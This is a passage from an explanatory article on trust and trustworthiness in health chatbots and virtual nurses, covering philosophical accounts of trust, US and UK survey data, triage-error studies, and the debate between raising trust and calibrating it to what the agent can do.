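# Trust and trustworthiness in conversational agents for patients

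## What trust and trustworthiness mean for a health chatbot

A conversational agent is software that a person uses by talking or typing in ordinary language. Those used by patients include text chatbots, voice assistants, and embodied conversational agents, which speak and gesture through an animated face or body. Some are general products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people also ask about their health. Hospitals, insurers and health companies offer others for a single purpose, such as checking symptoms or reminding someone to take a medicine. Patients usually use the agent alone, with no clinician reading the conversation, and decide for themselves what to do with the answer.

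Trust is an attitude of the patient, while trustworthiness is a property of the agent and the people who run it. A patient can trust a chatbot that gives bad advice or distrust one that gives good advice, and designers disagree about how to respond. Some try to raise trust so that more patients benefit from useful tools. Others try to match trust to the agent's abilities, which they call calibrated trust. Others would work only on trustworthiness, even if trust falls, and some hold that patients should trust only the people behind the agent.

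### One headache, four cases

A patient might ask a health chatbot, "I've had a terrible headache since this afternoon. Do I need to see a doctor?" Most headaches are harmless, but a sudden and very severe one can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, which is an emergency.

Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, describes a study in which researchers gave volunteers medical scenarios and asked them to consult a chatbot. Two volunteers described the same life-threatening scenario in slightly different words. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room immediately. The other left that phrase out, and the chatbot told them to take aspirin and stay home.

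Suppose there are two chatbots. The first is built to ask how fast a headache came on, however the patient describes it, and it identifies nearly all the dangerous ones. The second identifies them only when the patient happens to use the right phrase. A patient with a dangerous headache who trusts the first chatbot goes to hospital and gets a scan. One who distrusts it gets the same correct advice, decides that a computer can't know, and goes to bed. This is under-trust, and it may kill her. If the second chatbot misses the danger, a patient who trusts it takes aspirin and stays home, which is over-trust. A patient who distrusts it ignores the advice, rings a nurse, and is better off.

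Trustworthiness depends on how an agent performs across the patients who might plausibly ask it a question, in the words they would plausibly use. The second chatbot would therefore have been unfit for the job even if one patient had typed the right phrase and got the right answer. A single bad answer is also weak evidence that an agent is untrustworthy, since even the first chatbot will sometimes miss a headache.

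### Trust, reliance and the patient's judgement

Trust here means a patient's willingness to depend on an agent when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Asking a chatbot how to spell "ibuprofen" requires no trust because little is at stake. Trust would also be unnecessary if the answer were guaranteed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes this point about people: if we were certain they would do what we rely on them to do, we would not need to trust them.

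Trustworthiness is the agent's actual fitness for patients to depend on it for a given task, whatever they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "trustworthiness is a property not an attitude", so it is distinct from trust, although ideally we trust the trustworthy. The same entry distinguishes justified trust, for which the person has good evidence, from well-grounded trust, where the other party really is trustworthy. A patient's trust can be justified without being well-grounded. For example, a patient might have asked the second chatbot about five ordinary headaches over the years, and each time it correctly told her not to worry. That record justifies her trust. But a chatbot that reassured everybody would have given her the same five answers, and when she asks about a sixth headache, she is trusting an agent that isn't trustworthy.

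Trust and trustworthiness can vary independently because they depend on different things. A patient's trust depends on what she can see or hear about, such as how fluent the answer is, whose logo appears above it and what her sister thought of it. Researchers call such features trust cues when a patient takes them as signs of trustworthiness. The agent's trustworthiness depends on how its makers trained and tested it and what they changed in the latest update, almost none of which she can observe. Her trust can therefore stay the same after an update makes the agent worse, or fall after a newspaper story even though the agent has not changed.

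A patient relies on an agent by following its advice or leaving a task to it. Reliance does not always show trust, because people also rely on things when they have nothing better. KFF (2026), an American health policy research and polling organisation, asked people who had used AI for health advice why they did so. For 19%, a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider, and for 18%, it was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Such people may follow a chatbot's advice while trusting it very little, and they may be right to follow it. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the advice is "substantially better than nothing", but an agent can be better than a patient's alternatives without being trustworthy.

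Philosophers use "reliance" broadly, to mean planning on something happening. A person who relies on an alarm clock in this sense is disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. Most philosophers think trust requires reliance and something more, perhaps the other party's goodwill. Whether software can meet that further requirement is a separate dispute.

Perceived trustworthiness is the patient's judgement of how trustworthy the agent is. It comes between the agent's real quality and her willingness to depend on it, and most questionnaires on trust in chatbots measure it. The usual way to divide it into factors comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions and named three factors that contribute to it. Ability is the other party's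 skill in the relevant domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable.

In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, all three factors are perceptions of the trusting party. An employee who wrongly believes that her manager is able and kind will trust him as much as if he were. The model also includes a general propensity to trust, which differs from person to person, and separates trust from the risk-taking that may follow from it. It explains why people trust and what they then do, but it is not a method for checking whether their trust is justified.

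When researchers apply the factors to a chatbot, they ask patients to rate whether it seems to know medicine, have their interests at heart and be honest. If a friendlier voice raises the scores, the researchers have learned that people find the chatbot more trustworthy with that voice, but not whether its advice improved. To find that out, they would have to assess the advice itself, for example by comparing it with what a panel of doctors would have said.

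### Why more trust is the wrong aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that public debate focuses on trust when it should focus on trustworthiness. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she rejects three common claims: that trust has declined, that we should have more of it, and that we should therefore rebuild it. Her case against the second applies most directly to health chatbots.

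O'Neill argues that more trust is not an intelligent aim. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have done better to trust him less. We should want more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. In her words, "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." We therefore have to judge whether someone is trustworthy before deciding whether to trust them. O'Neill proposes asking whether the other party is competent in the relevant matter, honest and reliable. All three are necessary. She has competent and honest friends whom she would not ask to post a letter, because they forget.

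The headache case shows why she needs the last test, reliability. The chatbot was competent in the sense that it had the medical knowledge, since one volunteer got the right answer from it. But it was unreliable, because it gave opposite advice about the same dangerous condition when the wording changed. Honesty is harder to apply to software, which has no intention to deceive in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalents are probably whether the chatbot presents its guesses as guesses and whether the company that sells it is candid about its testing.

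O'Neill's tests resemble the three factors of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Competence corresponds to ability, and honesty to much of integrity. A designer who confuses the two lists can easily and wrongly conclude that a good score on a trust questionnaire means the chatbot has passed O'Neill's tests. Her tests concern the chatbot's actual qualities, but the questionnaire measures only people's perceptions of them.

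O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that trust reveals little about trustworthiness, because people are often suspicious of the trustworthy and credulous towards the untrustworthy. As an example of misplaced mistrust, she cites parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles. She also rejects popularity as evidence. When an advertiser claims that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong, she answers that they can. According to OpenAI, as Riddle reports, more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day, but by O'Neill's reasoning that number is no evidence about the quality of what they read. She adds that evidence about trustworthiness is much harder to get than evidence about trust, partly because the untrustworthy must hide what they are. Chatbots present the same difficulty even without a motive to deceive,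 since a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one.

One can object that an excellent chatbot helps nobody if nobody trusts it, and that people also die from trusting too little. O'Neill recognizes this problem. Speaking of politicians in *Onora O'Neill* (Reisz, 2020), she said, "It's very miserable if you're trustworthy but not trusted." With a health tool, the person who suffers is the patient who goes to bed with the headache. O'Neill argues that an institution can't rebuild trust on other people's behalf, because trust is theirs to give, but it can be trustworthy and provide evidence of this that ordinary people can use. For example, the shop where she buys her socks takes them back without asking questions, which makes the shop vulnerable to her and so gives her a good reason to trust it.

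This argument refutes the idea that trust is worth raising for its own sake. Raising trust in an agent can still be justified if someone has already established the agent's quality and trust is raised by presenting the evidence of that quality, not by giving the agent a nicer face.

### "Trusted" in computer security

In an older use of the word, computer security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the system's security policy, the rules about who may see or do what. The label doesn't mean the component is reliable. In *Security Engineering*, Anderson reserves "trustworthy" for a component that won't fail.

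The usage goes back to the early decades of the field. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating computer systems defined a "trusted computing base" as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the security policy. Any component in the base could do harm, so engineers try to keep the base small. In the same sense, a patient trusts the clinic that holds her medical records, whether or not she likes the clinic, because it could leak them. She doesn't have to trust a passer-by with her records, even a dishonest one, because he has no access to them.

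If a clinic routes every first enquiry through a chatbot, the chatbot is trusted in the security engineer's sense, because its mistake can send home a patient who needs emergency care. This is true even if every patient dislikes the chatbot, since they still depend on it to reach a doctor. To a security engineer, then, "our trusted health assistant" means that patients are exposed to the assistant's failures. The engineer would ask what happens when it fails and who would notice.

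### Fit for which task?

Philosophers describe trust as a three-place relation: A trusts B to do X. O'Neill suggests that if a pollster asked whether you trust primary school teachers, the sensible reply would be "To do what?" She trusts a certain teacher to teach the reception class to read but not to drive the school minibus. In the standard example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, you trust a neighbour to water your plants while you are away but not to look after your daughter. Most philosophers take this three-place form as basic and think general trust in a person is built from it. A few think general trust comes first, and point to infants, who trust their mothers with no particular task in mind.

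A health chatbot can only be trustworthy for a particular task. An agent may be fit to explain what "benign" means on a biopsy report but unfit to judge chest pain. Explaining the term requires general medical knowledge, which the agent has. Judging the pain requires facts about the patient that she may not know to mention, and a mistake can be fatal.

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey, found that 22% of US adults said they use chatbots to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor, and 20% to understand lab results. These are mostly tasks of explanation, but 25% said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. All of this can happen in the same text box, so a patient who has learned to trust the agent's explanations gets no signal when she moves on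 to a task it does less well.

Performance can differ sharply even within one task. In a second study that Riddle reports, researchers tested chatbot advice on how urgently a patient should seek care, and in 52% of the emergency cases the advice treated the problem as less serious than it was. One of the missed cases was a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, whose breathing was about to fail. Yet Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, one of the researchers, said that ChatGPT got the textbook emergencies right. The errors came in more complicated cases, where the chatbot had to judge how long the patient could safely wait, and it sometimes overstated the urgency and sometimes understated it. OpenAI objected that the study did not represent the way people really use ChatGPT. This objection also concerns the task, since how well an agent handles written cases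 is weak evidence of how well it handles a worried person's incomplete description.

Doctors who recommend chatbots tend to recommend them for some tasks and not others. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor at Harvard Medical School who studies AI, discourages people from using them to sort out emergencies. He thinks a good time to use one is just before or after seeing a doctor, when the patient wants to understand her condition and someone else will catch the chatbot's mistakes.

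### How many people ask, and how many trust the answers

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots health questions. The share who do so at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to a second poll by KFF (2026). Two surveys from late 2025 examined users' opinions of the answers in more detail: Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* and a Gallup survey described by Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*.

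| Survey of US adults | When, and how many people | Use of AI for health | What users think of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2026; 3,488 | 34% ever, for at least one of eight reasons | 47% find them extremely or very helpful, 5% unhelpful |
| KFF | May 2026; 2,480 | 29% at least monthly | 69% of monthly users feel able to tell true from false |
| KFF | February to March 2026; 1,343 | 32% in the past year | 69% of those who asked about physical health trust AI at least "a fair amount" |
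| Raynes and Maese | October to December 2025; over 5,500 | 25% ever | 33% of recent users trust them, 34% distrust them |
| Pew Research Center | October 2025; 5,111 | 22% at least sometimes | 18% call them highly accurate, 23% not accurate |

King's Health Partners (2026) and its partners surveyed 2,093 adults in Britain in March 2026, according to Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice*. They found that 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. One in five of those who sought advice from AI said it had not encouraged them to see a professional.

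In KFF's poll, 69% of American users trusted AI tools to provide reliable health information, while in Gallup's, 33% trusted the answers. Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. KFF counted "a fair amount" as trust, while Gallup let respondents say that they neither trusted nor distrusted the information, and a third did. In the Pew survey, only 18% of users rated the information "highly accurate", while 65% of people who get health information from providers gave that information the same rating. Overall, most users seem to have moderate trust in chatbots, and few have strong trust. The questions also cover health information in general. KFF asked separately about mental health, where 62% of users trust AI, but patients could not report that they would trust a chatbot with a lab result but not with chest pain.

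Trust is far more common among people who use chatbots than among those who don't. In the March poll, only 18% of adults who had not asked AI about their physical health trusted it on health. Pew Research Center found that 45% of people who often get health information from chatbots call it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who do so sometimes or rarely. Good experiences may have built that trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have kept asking. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, and either could be true even if the chatbots' answers were wrong.

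The Gallup survey also found that some people relied on AI health information without strongly trusting it. Of the people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of the information, while 14% said that it had led them to skip a visit to a provider. Even if all of the 4% were among those who skipped a visit, about 10% of recent users skipped one because of information they did not strongly trust.

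## The case for raising patients' trust

KFF's polling showed that most American adults still do not use chatbots for health, and that few non-users trust them. People who want to raise trust see this as a loss, because a chatbot helps a patient only if she opens it, tells it what is wrong and acts on the answer. A patient who distrusts it may stop at any of these points. If she does, halving the chatbot's error rate would not help her.

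Patients lose the most by distrusting a good chatbot when they have nowhere else to go for advice. A patient with a family doctor can ignore the chatbot and ring the surgery, but one who can't afford a visit loses the only advice she was likely to get. Shame, like cost, can keep people from seeing a doctor. *What Drives Patient Preferences for AI Chatbots Over Doctors?* (Liu, Zou and Yang, 2026) reports a survey in which people who perceived more stigma about their health were more inclined to confide in chatbots. If these patients come to distrust chatbots too, they may not tell anyone about their health problems.

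### What patients leave out, and what they ignore

People seem to tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote imaginary reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Moritz Reis and his colleagues told some of them, chosen at random, that an AI chatbot would read the report, and told the others that a doctor would. The reports for the chatbot were less useful for judging how urgently the writer needed care. They were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6, according to Techno-Science's *Patients do not behave the same way with an AI*. In the headache case, omitting even one phrase changed the advice from "go to the emergency room" to "take aspirin".

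Distrust may explain the difference. Techno-Science mentions worries about privacy and a common belief that AI recognises only standard patterns and can't grasp what is particular to a person. But the experiment varied who would read the report, not how much the writer trusted the reader, and some people may simply think a machine needs fewer words. By contrast, *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which people disclosed more to SimSensei, a virtual healthcare interviewer, when they thought it was automated than when they thought a human was operating it. Patients probably find it easier to tell a machine something embarrassing, but take less trouble over the details.

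Patients can also ignore correct advice, which costs the health system money. *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier Dutch study of an app that rates photographs of moles. The app increased the detection of cancerous and precancerous lesions by 32%, but claims for harmless lesions tripled or quadrupled. These claims doubled even among users whom the app had rated low-risk, so the rating apparently did not reassure them. If they had believed it, doctors would have had fewer harmless moles to examine.

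### The virtual nurse

Researchers in Boston built the best-known agent of this kind for patients who were about to leave hospital. The average patient goes home with ten medicines, after a discharge conversation that typically lasts less than eight minutes. Boston Medical Center had a better procedure, in which a nurse taught each patient from a personal booklet. *A reengineered hospital discharge program to decrease rehospitalization* (2009) reports that this procedure cut return visits to the hospital and emergency room by 30% in a trial with 749 patients. But it took up to an extra hour of a nurse's time per patient, which made it hard for other hospitals to adopt.

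In *Taking the Time to Care* (2009), Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack describe the animated nurse they designed to take over the teaching. It appeared on a touch screen that staff wheeled to the bed. It spoke in a synthetic voice and pointed to the pages of the booklet, and the patient replied by touching one of a few short phrases. It also asked questions to check the patient's understanding. If she kept getting them wrong, or asked something it couldn't answer, it alerted a human nurse.

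The designers called their system a relational agent, meaning one that tries to build a relationship with users as well as inform them. It greeted patients by name, made small talk before the main conversation, joked, expressed sympathy and offered breaks. To test whether this behaviour mattered, the team randomly assigned people to either this agent or a version without the relational behaviour.

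A conversational agent that gives discharge instructions was tested first on 30 volunteers pretending to be patients, then on 19 real patients using their own medical details. The 19 patients rated their trust in the agent at 6.7 out of 7 on average, and 74% said they would rather get their discharge instructions from it than from a doctor or nurse. Another 16% had no preference. Those who preferred the agent usually cited time, and one explained that "doctors are always in a hurry".

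These are striking results for people with little experience of computers, but they come from 19 patients after a single session. The comparison between the two versions is more informative. Patients who got the relational version rated the information as more useful, even though the versions differed in their social talk and not in their medical content. An advocate of raising trust would count this as a benefit, since patients who think information is useful are more likely to remember it and act on it. But the friendliness changed patients' opinion of the information without improving the information itself.

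A larger group of patients was less enthusiastic. In *Response to a Relational Agent by Hospital Patients with Depressive Symptoms*, Bickmore, Mitchell and colleagues analysed responses from 131 patients who had used the virtual nurse in a later trial. Of these patients, 36% preferred the agent, 24% preferred a doctor or nurse, and 40% were neutral. They write in the abstract that most patients preferred the agent, which these figures don't support, but about three-quarters were at least as happy with the agent as with a doctor or nurse.

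The same study measured the patient's bond with the agent, using a questionnaire that psychologists designed for patients and therapists. The bond was stronger among patients with poor health literacy (5.9 out of 7, against 5.4 for the rest) and among the 19 with symptoms of major depression (6.2 against 5.5). This supports the claim that a trusted agent can reach people whom ordinary care serves badly. Patients with a stronger bond also asked more questions and were more likely to say they would follow the agent's advice. But the correlation with following advice was only 0.32, so the bond accounts for about a tenth of the variation in what patients said they would do, and the study did not check what they actually did. Tobias Kowatsch and colleagues in Switzerland later applied the idea of a working bond to text chatbots that coached children with obesity and asthma.

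The trial compared usual care with the agent plus other improvements to discharge, and its main outcome was readmission. HealthWorks Collective, a health blog, reported that a month after discharge, patients who had used the virtual nurse were more likely to know their diagnosis and to have made a follow-up appointment. Both benefits are worth having, but neither was the main outcome, and the trial's design can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of half an hour of patient teaching.

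### How designers raise trust

In theory, small talk builds trust because strangers start with safe subjects and learn something about each other before anything is at stake. Hoegen and colleagues describe an early test in which small talk made REA, an animated estate agent, seem more trustworthy, but only to extroverts. In their own experiment, 30 people talked for 15 to 20 minutes with a voice agent, which for half of them copied features such as the speed, pitch and length of their sentences. People who speak slowly and leave pauses trusted the copying agent more, but those who speak fast and interrupt were indifferent to it. Designers who add either feature should therefore expect it to affect only some patients.

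Recalling earlier sessions is meant to show that the agent is paying attention to this patient in particular. Researchers at Penn State had 382 people visit a medical chatbot twice, about two weeks apart. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, concluded that such systems should remember personal details like a patient's job and hobbies as well as her medical history. But Rowe reports in *The AI doc will see you, if that's OK with you* that in an earlier study from Penn State and the University of California, Santa Barbara, patients were more likely to find an AI health chatbot intrusive if it already knew their history and talked to them on familiar terms.

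To express empathy, an agent has to recognise when a patient mentions something distressing and respond with concern before going on. Patients don't always want this. In *Towards a Model for Building Trust and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Seitz, Bekmeier-Feuerhahn and colleagues (2020) had people consult a symptom-checking chatbot about a cold or a bladder infection and then interviewed them. In preliminary results from the first four interviews, people expected politeness but found empathy from a chatbot inauthentic. They mainly wanted a fast and accurate assessment. Four interviews are weak evidence, but empathy may suit the Boston patients better because they were in hospital beds with a lot of time to fill, whereas the people interviewed here had come with a single question.

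Designers use professional dress to give an agent the authority of an occupation or an institution. The Boston team drew the virtual nurse with a hospital badge and printed its picture on the booklet next to a picture of the patient's own doctor. In *Optimizing appreciation and persuasion of embodied conversational agents for health behavior change*, Kramer, van Velsen and colleagues (2023) presented 732 older adults with three animated agents and three health topics. When an agent's appearance suited the topic, people found it more persuasive and were more willing to use it.

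The most cited early advice on appearance and body language comes from *Embodiment and Interaction Design Guidelines for Designing Credible, Trustworthy Embodied Conversational Agents* (Cowell and Stanney, 2003). Users generally preferred a young character of their own ethnicity and had no significant preference for its gender. They trusted a character with trustworthy facial behaviour far more than a "non-trusting" one, but adding trustworthy gestures and posture didn't significantly increase their trust. Users of the non-trusting character also made more mistakes and felt less in control. This is some of the best early evidence that distrust causes practical problems, although an off-putting character may also just be distracting. The study shows that designers should avoid a shifty manner, but not that they should keep adding charm to an agent people already find acceptable.

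Presenting the agent as a clinician's assistant has a larger and better-measured effect. Swain and colleagues asked 879 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel to imagine using an app to check a mole. Each person saw two results from AI alone and two from AI supervised by a dermatologist. Average trust was 65.7 out of 100 for AI alone and 76.9 with the dermatologist. Seitz and colleagues' interviewees also welcomed a human doctor behind the chatbot, partly because they wanted somebody to be responsible if the assessment was wrong.

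Finally, an agent can reduce the patient's uncertainty about what it is doing. It can repeat her symptoms back to her, offer set answers, say where its medical information comes from, and explain how it reached its conclusion. In the interviews by Seitz and colleagues, this mattered more than social skill. Unlike a smile or a badge, repeating symptoms back also lets the patient correct a mistake, so it can improve the advice as well as her opinion of it.

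### Does trust lead to use, and use to health?

Much of the evidence that trust leads to use comes from acceptance studies, which ask people what they think of a technology and whether they intend to use it. *Healthcare Voice AI Assistants* (Zhan, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 300 users of voice assistants such as Alexa. In a statistical model of their answers, trust predicted the intention to use an assistant for healthcare with a coefficient of 0.737, where 1 would be a perfect relationship, and accounted for 54% of the variation in intention.

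In the same model, perceived usefulness had the largest estimated effect on trust (0.277), followed by worries about privacy (−0.173), the credibility of the content (0.159) and worries about security (−0.138). The effect of human-likeness was only 0.076. If these estimates are right, a company that wants patients to trust its voice assistant should spend money on useful answers and data protection before personality.

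The figure of 0.737 is less impressive than it looks. Trust was the model's only predictor of intention, so the coefficient is essentially the plain correlation between the two. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.685 with intention, nearly as high. People who find an assistant useful may both trust it and plan to use it, even if trust itself has little effect on their plans. All the answers also came from one questionnaire, which can't show whether trust comes before intention.

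Swain and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they varied the source of the advice themselves. Supervision by a dermatologist multiplied the odds of a stronger intention to follow the advice by 1.7, and they attributed the whole effect to trust. But the scenarios did not establish whether the app was right. After a low-risk result, the researchers counted "I would not seek any further medical assessment" as high adherence, though that choice would be dangerous if the mole were a melanoma. A real dermatologist might catch the app's error, so supervision could improve the advice as well as increase trust.

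A few studies record what people did. In *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* (2026), young people who clicked on a help link that the chatbot suggested had an average trust score of 3.68, against 3.14 for those who didn't. This is a large difference, but those who clicked may have been more trusting to begin with.

Trust is not enough if something else keeps patients from using an agent. The Boston team adapted the virtual nurse for patients to use at home after discharge. AHRQ's *Virtual Patient Advocate to Reduce Ambulatory Adverse Drug Events* (2011), a summary from the US government agency that paid for the work, reports that only four of the 24 patients assigned to the agent ever logged in. Brian Jack, who led the project, blamed the lack of internet access in patients' homes. The four who logged in returned about eight times each and generated 31 alerts, more than half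 of them about possible side effects. A designer who looked only at the number of users might have mistaken the lack of access for distrust and given the agent a warmer voice.

Supplying phones can solve the problem of access. Omole (2025) describes two trials in which researchers did this for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. 44% of the participants had limited health literacy, and those who received a relational agent used it for a median of 95 to 98 days. An earlier pilot of the approach, *The Atrial Fibrillation Health Literacy Information Technology Trial* (2020), found better quality of life and better self-reported use of blood thinners, but it had no active control group, so the benefit may have come from the extra attention. Trivedi (2025) tested automated phone calls for the same condition in a trial that had to end early, and found no significant difference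 between the groups.

Other recent trials also had mixed results. In *Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle* (2026), systolic blood pressure fell by about 5 mmHg among participants with hypertension after a chatbot coached them to change their habits. That is a useful fall, but it comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports on 1,297 parents whose children were eligible for the HPV vaccine. Talking to a chatbot increased their intention to vaccinate, and the increase was still present after 15 days but not after 45. Ordinary public health materials had a longer effect. Neither increased the number of children whom parents reported as vaccinated, so studies that measure only intention cannot establish that more children get vaccinated.

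These trials test whether an agent helps, but not whether it would help more if patients trusted it more. To find that out, researchers would have to give two groups the same agent, raise trust in only one group, and compare the groups' health over time.

### When more reliance does good

Even if raising trust leads patients to follow more of the agent's advice, whether they benefit still depends on how often the advice is right and how much harm wrong advice does. Let p be the share of advice that is right. A patient gains b by following right advice and loses h by following wrong advice, compared with what she would have done otherwise. The expected gain from following one more piece of advice is then pb − (1 − p)h, which is positive only if p is greater than h/(b + h).

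If b = 1 and h = 5, one mistake cancels out five successes, and the threshold is 5/6, or 83.3%. If a friendlier voice persuades patients to follow another 100 pieces of advice and 80% of them are right, patients gain 80 and lose 100, for a net harm of 20. If 90% are right, they gain 90 and lose 50, for a net benefit of 40. A trust questionnaire could show the same improvement in both cases.

The threshold changes with the task and the patient, as some invented values show:

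| Situation | b | h | Share of advice that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a test result that a doctor will go over later | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The example above | 1 | 5 | 83.3% |
| The same advice for a patient with no other care | 2 | 5 | 71.4% |
| Deciding whether chest pain can wait | 1 | 50 | 98.0% |

The third row illustrates the adoption argument. Correct advice helps a patient more if she would otherwise get none, so an agent that is right 80% of the time can harm well-served patients on balance and still help her. But she may also have nobody to catch wrong advice. If that doubles h to 10, the threshold goes back up to 83.3%. People without a doctor therefore have the most to gain from a good agent but may also have the most to lose from a bad one, so pointing to their needs doesn't settle whether they should trust agents more.

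The calculation assumes that patients are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. The result improves if they can tell the two apart even slightly. With the agent that is right 80% of the time, patients break even if they are 1.25 times as likely to follow a right answer as a wrong one. The agent that is right 90% of the time does net harm only if patients are more than 1.8 times as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one.

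Accuracy also has to be measured separately for each task. In the study that Riddle reports, a chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases, so it was right in at most 48%. At that accuracy, more reliance would help only if the harm from a missed emergency were smaller than the benefit from a recognised one. The same chatbot might be easily accurate enough for reliance to help when it explains a biopsy report, but a warmer manner would raise reliance on both kinds of answer.

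The virtual nurse was in a much better position. It spoke from scripts covering 2,254 medicines, and doctors reviewed samples of what it would say about each one. It also passed an average of 2.4 unresolved questions per patient to a human nurse. With p close to 1 and a person to handle the questions it couldn't resolve, the Boston team had good reason to want patients to trust it. A company can give the same small talk and sympathy to a chatbot that writes each answer afresh, but it can't assume the same p. It would have to measure p to know whether the extra trust was helping patients.

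## The case for matching trust to what the agent can do

People who favour calibrated trust want each patient's trust to match what the agent can do. They don't aim simply to raise trust, because a friendlier voice can make patients follow wrong answers as well as right ones, or to lower it, because too little trust can also be fatal.

### From autopilots to robots

The idea comes from research on machines that professionals operate. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and rejecting automation that would have helped "disuse."

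Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), argued that whether people rely on a machine too much or too little depends partly on how well their trust matches what it can do. In one of their examples, pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. In another, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of using them.

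Lee and See use "calibration" for the overall match between trust and capability, but they thought people's trust should also have resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. A patient's trust has poor resolution if she rates it seven out of ten for a chatbot that is right 60% of the time and eight for one that is right 95% of the time. Her trust is specific to the function if she trusts a chatbot with a lab result but not with chest pain, and specific to the time if it falls when an update makes the chatbot worse.

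General suspicion is a poor substitute for matching trust to what the agent can do. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine. This is a single surprising result and doesn't come from patients, but it is a reason to doubt that making patients warier of all chatbots would make them better at spotting bad advice.

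Later researchers extended the idea to machines that behave more like colleagues. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, considered robots that work alongside people for months or years. They define trust calibration as the process in which a person keeps adjusting her perception of the robot's trustworthiness to match its actual trustworthiness, to minimize errors in her predictions about it. The robot can help by raising trust that is too low, which they call trust repair, or by lowering trust that is too high, which they call trust dampening.

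Patients are less able than members of a team to learn from an agent's mistakes how far to trust it, because they often don't find out whether its advice was right and may not survive the first serious mistake. Excessive trust would therefore have to be reduced mostly before a mistake happens, for example by telling patients that the chatbot often misjudges urgency. Trials need to show whether patients heed such warnings.

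De Visser and colleagues also propose that teammates build up goodwill, which lets the relationship survive an occasional failure. This is useful when the robot is basically competent, but it could be harmful with a health chatbot, because a patient who has grown fond of the chatbot may excuse an error that should have lowered her trust.

### Trust for the right reason

Trust can also match an agent's quality by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does.

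Their example is a system with a polished interface. A company with a large budget can pay for both a good model and a good interface, so the two often go together. But suppose a user trusts the system because of its interface. If the company then made the model worse without changing the interface, she would trust the system just as much. Her trust was therefore unwarranted even while the model was good.

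Researchers can test how much of people's trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the real quality of the system, and measuring it again. They could handicap the model, for example, or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes with quality, the more of it was warranted. The same reasoning applies to distrust, and Jacovi and colleagues count warranted distrust of a poor system as an outcome its developers should want.

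By this standard, the extra trust that patients in Boston placed in the virtual nurse's information because of its small talk was unwarranted. It need not have harmed anyone, because the information was good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such cases, saying that warranted trust will usually be appropriate but that appropriate trust need not be warranted. However, trust gained through small talk stays appropriate only while the information stays good. If the hospital had replaced the nurse's scripts with worse ones, the small talk would still have increased patients' trust in them.

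Health researchers have rarely run this kind of test. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments that compared people's trust in a system with what it could do. They found 96, only two of them about medicine. Various other health papers were excluded, many because they tried to raise trust regardless of the system's capabilities. Most of what is known about calibration therefore comes from tasks like screening baggage and supervising self-driving cars, usually with students or online volunteers. None of the 96 papers reported a field study.

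### Why a cue can mislead

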